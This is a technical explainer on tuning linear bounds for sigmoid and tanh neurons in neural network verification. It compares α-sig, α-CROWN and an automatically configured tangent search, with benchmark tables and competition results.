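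α-sig stores one slope per neuron and uses it for whichever line back-substitution needs. In networks with several hidden layers, changing the slopes in a later layer can change the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient, so the neuron switches from its upper to its lower line. The printed algorithm recomputes these signs at every iteration, but it clips the slopes before doing so. A neuron on [−1, 2] could then carry a slope of 0.7 from its upper line to its lower line, where the maximum is 0.582. That lower line would be 0.32 above the curve at the right end. Clipping again after computing the signs, or storing separate slopes for the two lines, avoids the problem.

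### Why the best tangents match the envelopes

The tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron is the region between its two envelopes. If the intervals are fixed, back-substitution can match a solver that works with these envelopes by tuning the single line it uses on each side.

At any point z, the upper envelope equals the lowest valid tangent. When a solver maximises v over the region between the envelopes, each envelope can be replaced with the line tangent to it at the solution's pre-activation. The line and the envelope have the same height and slope there, so the solution still satisfies the conditions for a maximum. Because the new problem is linear, those conditions guarantee that the solution is its true maximum, and back-substitution with those lines gives the same upper bound on v. This argument assumes that the solver does not also use l and u as separate constraints that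 are binding at the solution.

In the two-neuron network, the envelope solution is at x₁ = −0.48 and x₂ = 0.75, where z₁ = 0.770 and z₂ = −0.730. The maximum there is −0.429, equal to the limit that the best tangents give.

An optimiser may not find these tangents. With two or more hidden layers, the final bound contains products of slopes, so optimising it is no longer a convex problem and gradient steps could stop at a poor solution. Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments the bounds rose smoothly to what appeared to be the global optimum.

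### α-sig against α-CROWN

They tested α-sig on randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers and a linear output layer. The task was to find the best lower bound on the sum of the outputs when every input ranges over [−1, 1]. Both methods ran for 300 iterations. In one experiment all networks had the same distribution of weights, and in the other the weights became smaller from the first network to the fifth. The table shows how much tighter (+) or looser (−) α-sig's bound was, as a range over five networks of each size, and the average running times.

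| Neurons per layer | Same weights | Shrinking weights | α-CROWN time | α-sig time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −33.0% to +17.9% | −31.8% to +8.0% | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 10 | −2.7% to +28.1% | −28.1% to +14.6% | 37.8 s | 0.11 s |
| 50 | +0.5% to +1.3% | −9.6% to +0.8% | 38.3 s | 0.17 s |
| 100 | +0.5% to +0.7% | −1.6% to +0.4% | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 500 | about +1.0% | +0.03% to +1.1% | 53.4 s | 2.65 s |
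| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.8% | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

α-sig gave the tighter bound on 42 of the 60 networks, usually by about 1% or less. Its losses on small networks were much larger. Chevalier and colleagues attribute them to the intervals: α-sig started from plain interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN computed tighter intervals of its own.

α-CROWN tuned touching points for sigmoid before α-sig, although the α-sig paper presents its method as the first tunable relaxation of sigmoid that is as tight as possible. α-sig tunes the slope instead, but a slope and a touching point describe the same tangents, so the two methods should reach the same bound given identical intervals and perfect optimisation. The measured differences are therefore due to the intervals, starting points and optimisers at least as much as to the bounding lines.

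The speed comparison is also hard to interpret. α-CROWN took about 38 seconds on networks with either 5 or 100 neurons per layer, so most of that time was probably fixed overhead. At 1,000 neurons, α-sig was about eight times faster, but it skipped tightening the intervals.

Very wide intervals may explain why the two methods nearly agree on the largest networks. With 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and an average weight of about 2 in absolute value, interval arithmetic allows a pre-activation to vary by about 1,000 in each direction. Every useful tangent is then almost flat, so there is little to tune. In one trial, α-CROWN stopped with an error message that the intervals were too loose for its sigmoid code, possibly because they went beyond its tables of tangent points.

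### Configuring the search in advance

König and colleagues tune the search for the tangent points rather than the points themselves. They keep CROWN's three cases, but the search's starting value and multiplication factor determine where the lines touch. An automatic configuration program tries different settings on verification problems and keeps those that give the best bounds, so the verifier needs no gradients.

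Because the search stops at the first valid point it reaches, the touching points on mixed intervals shift away from 0. With the earlier example's settings (a start at 0.01 and a factor of 2), the upper touching point in the two-neuron network moves from 0.458 to 0.64. This change alone improves the limit from −0.105 to −0.301.

On standard robustness benchmarks for sigmoid and tanh networks, König and colleagues report that the average lower bound improved by 25% over CROWN. They divide each improvement by the new bound rather than by CROWN's, which inflates large gains, so an improvement of 184% on their scale is about 65% of CROWN's bound. The number of proofs rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600, so most of the improved bounds were still too loose to prove the property.

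They compare against plain CROWN because, they say, α-CROWN's tuning was not available for tanh, although the library's project page lists it from 2021. The benchmarks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but α-CROWN's 182 additional proofs out of 800 suggest that adjusting the tangents for each property helps much more than configuring the search once.

### Competition results

α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned bounds with splitting, also won the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Verified-Intelligence reports that it ranked first on every scored benchmark. The ranking covers the complete tool on many kinds of network, so it does not show how much the bounds for sigmoid and tanh contributed.

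One benchmark from the 2023 competition contains sigmoids. A network takes electricity demand as input and outputs a plan for running a set of power plants, and the verifier has to prove that the plan respects physical limits. The calculation also involves ReLU, sine, multiplication and squares. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* reports results on the benchmark's 23 problems, one of which has a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without splitting, 21 by splitting only the ReLU neurons, and all 22 by also splitting the curved functions.

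Tuned bounds for S-shaped functions are also useful for proving properties other than robustness. In December 2025, auto_LiRPA extended its bounds on a network's derivatives to more functions, including sigmoid and tanh. With these bounds, it can verify that a system controlled by a neural network returns to a stable state, a property that depends on how the network's output changes as well as on the output itself.
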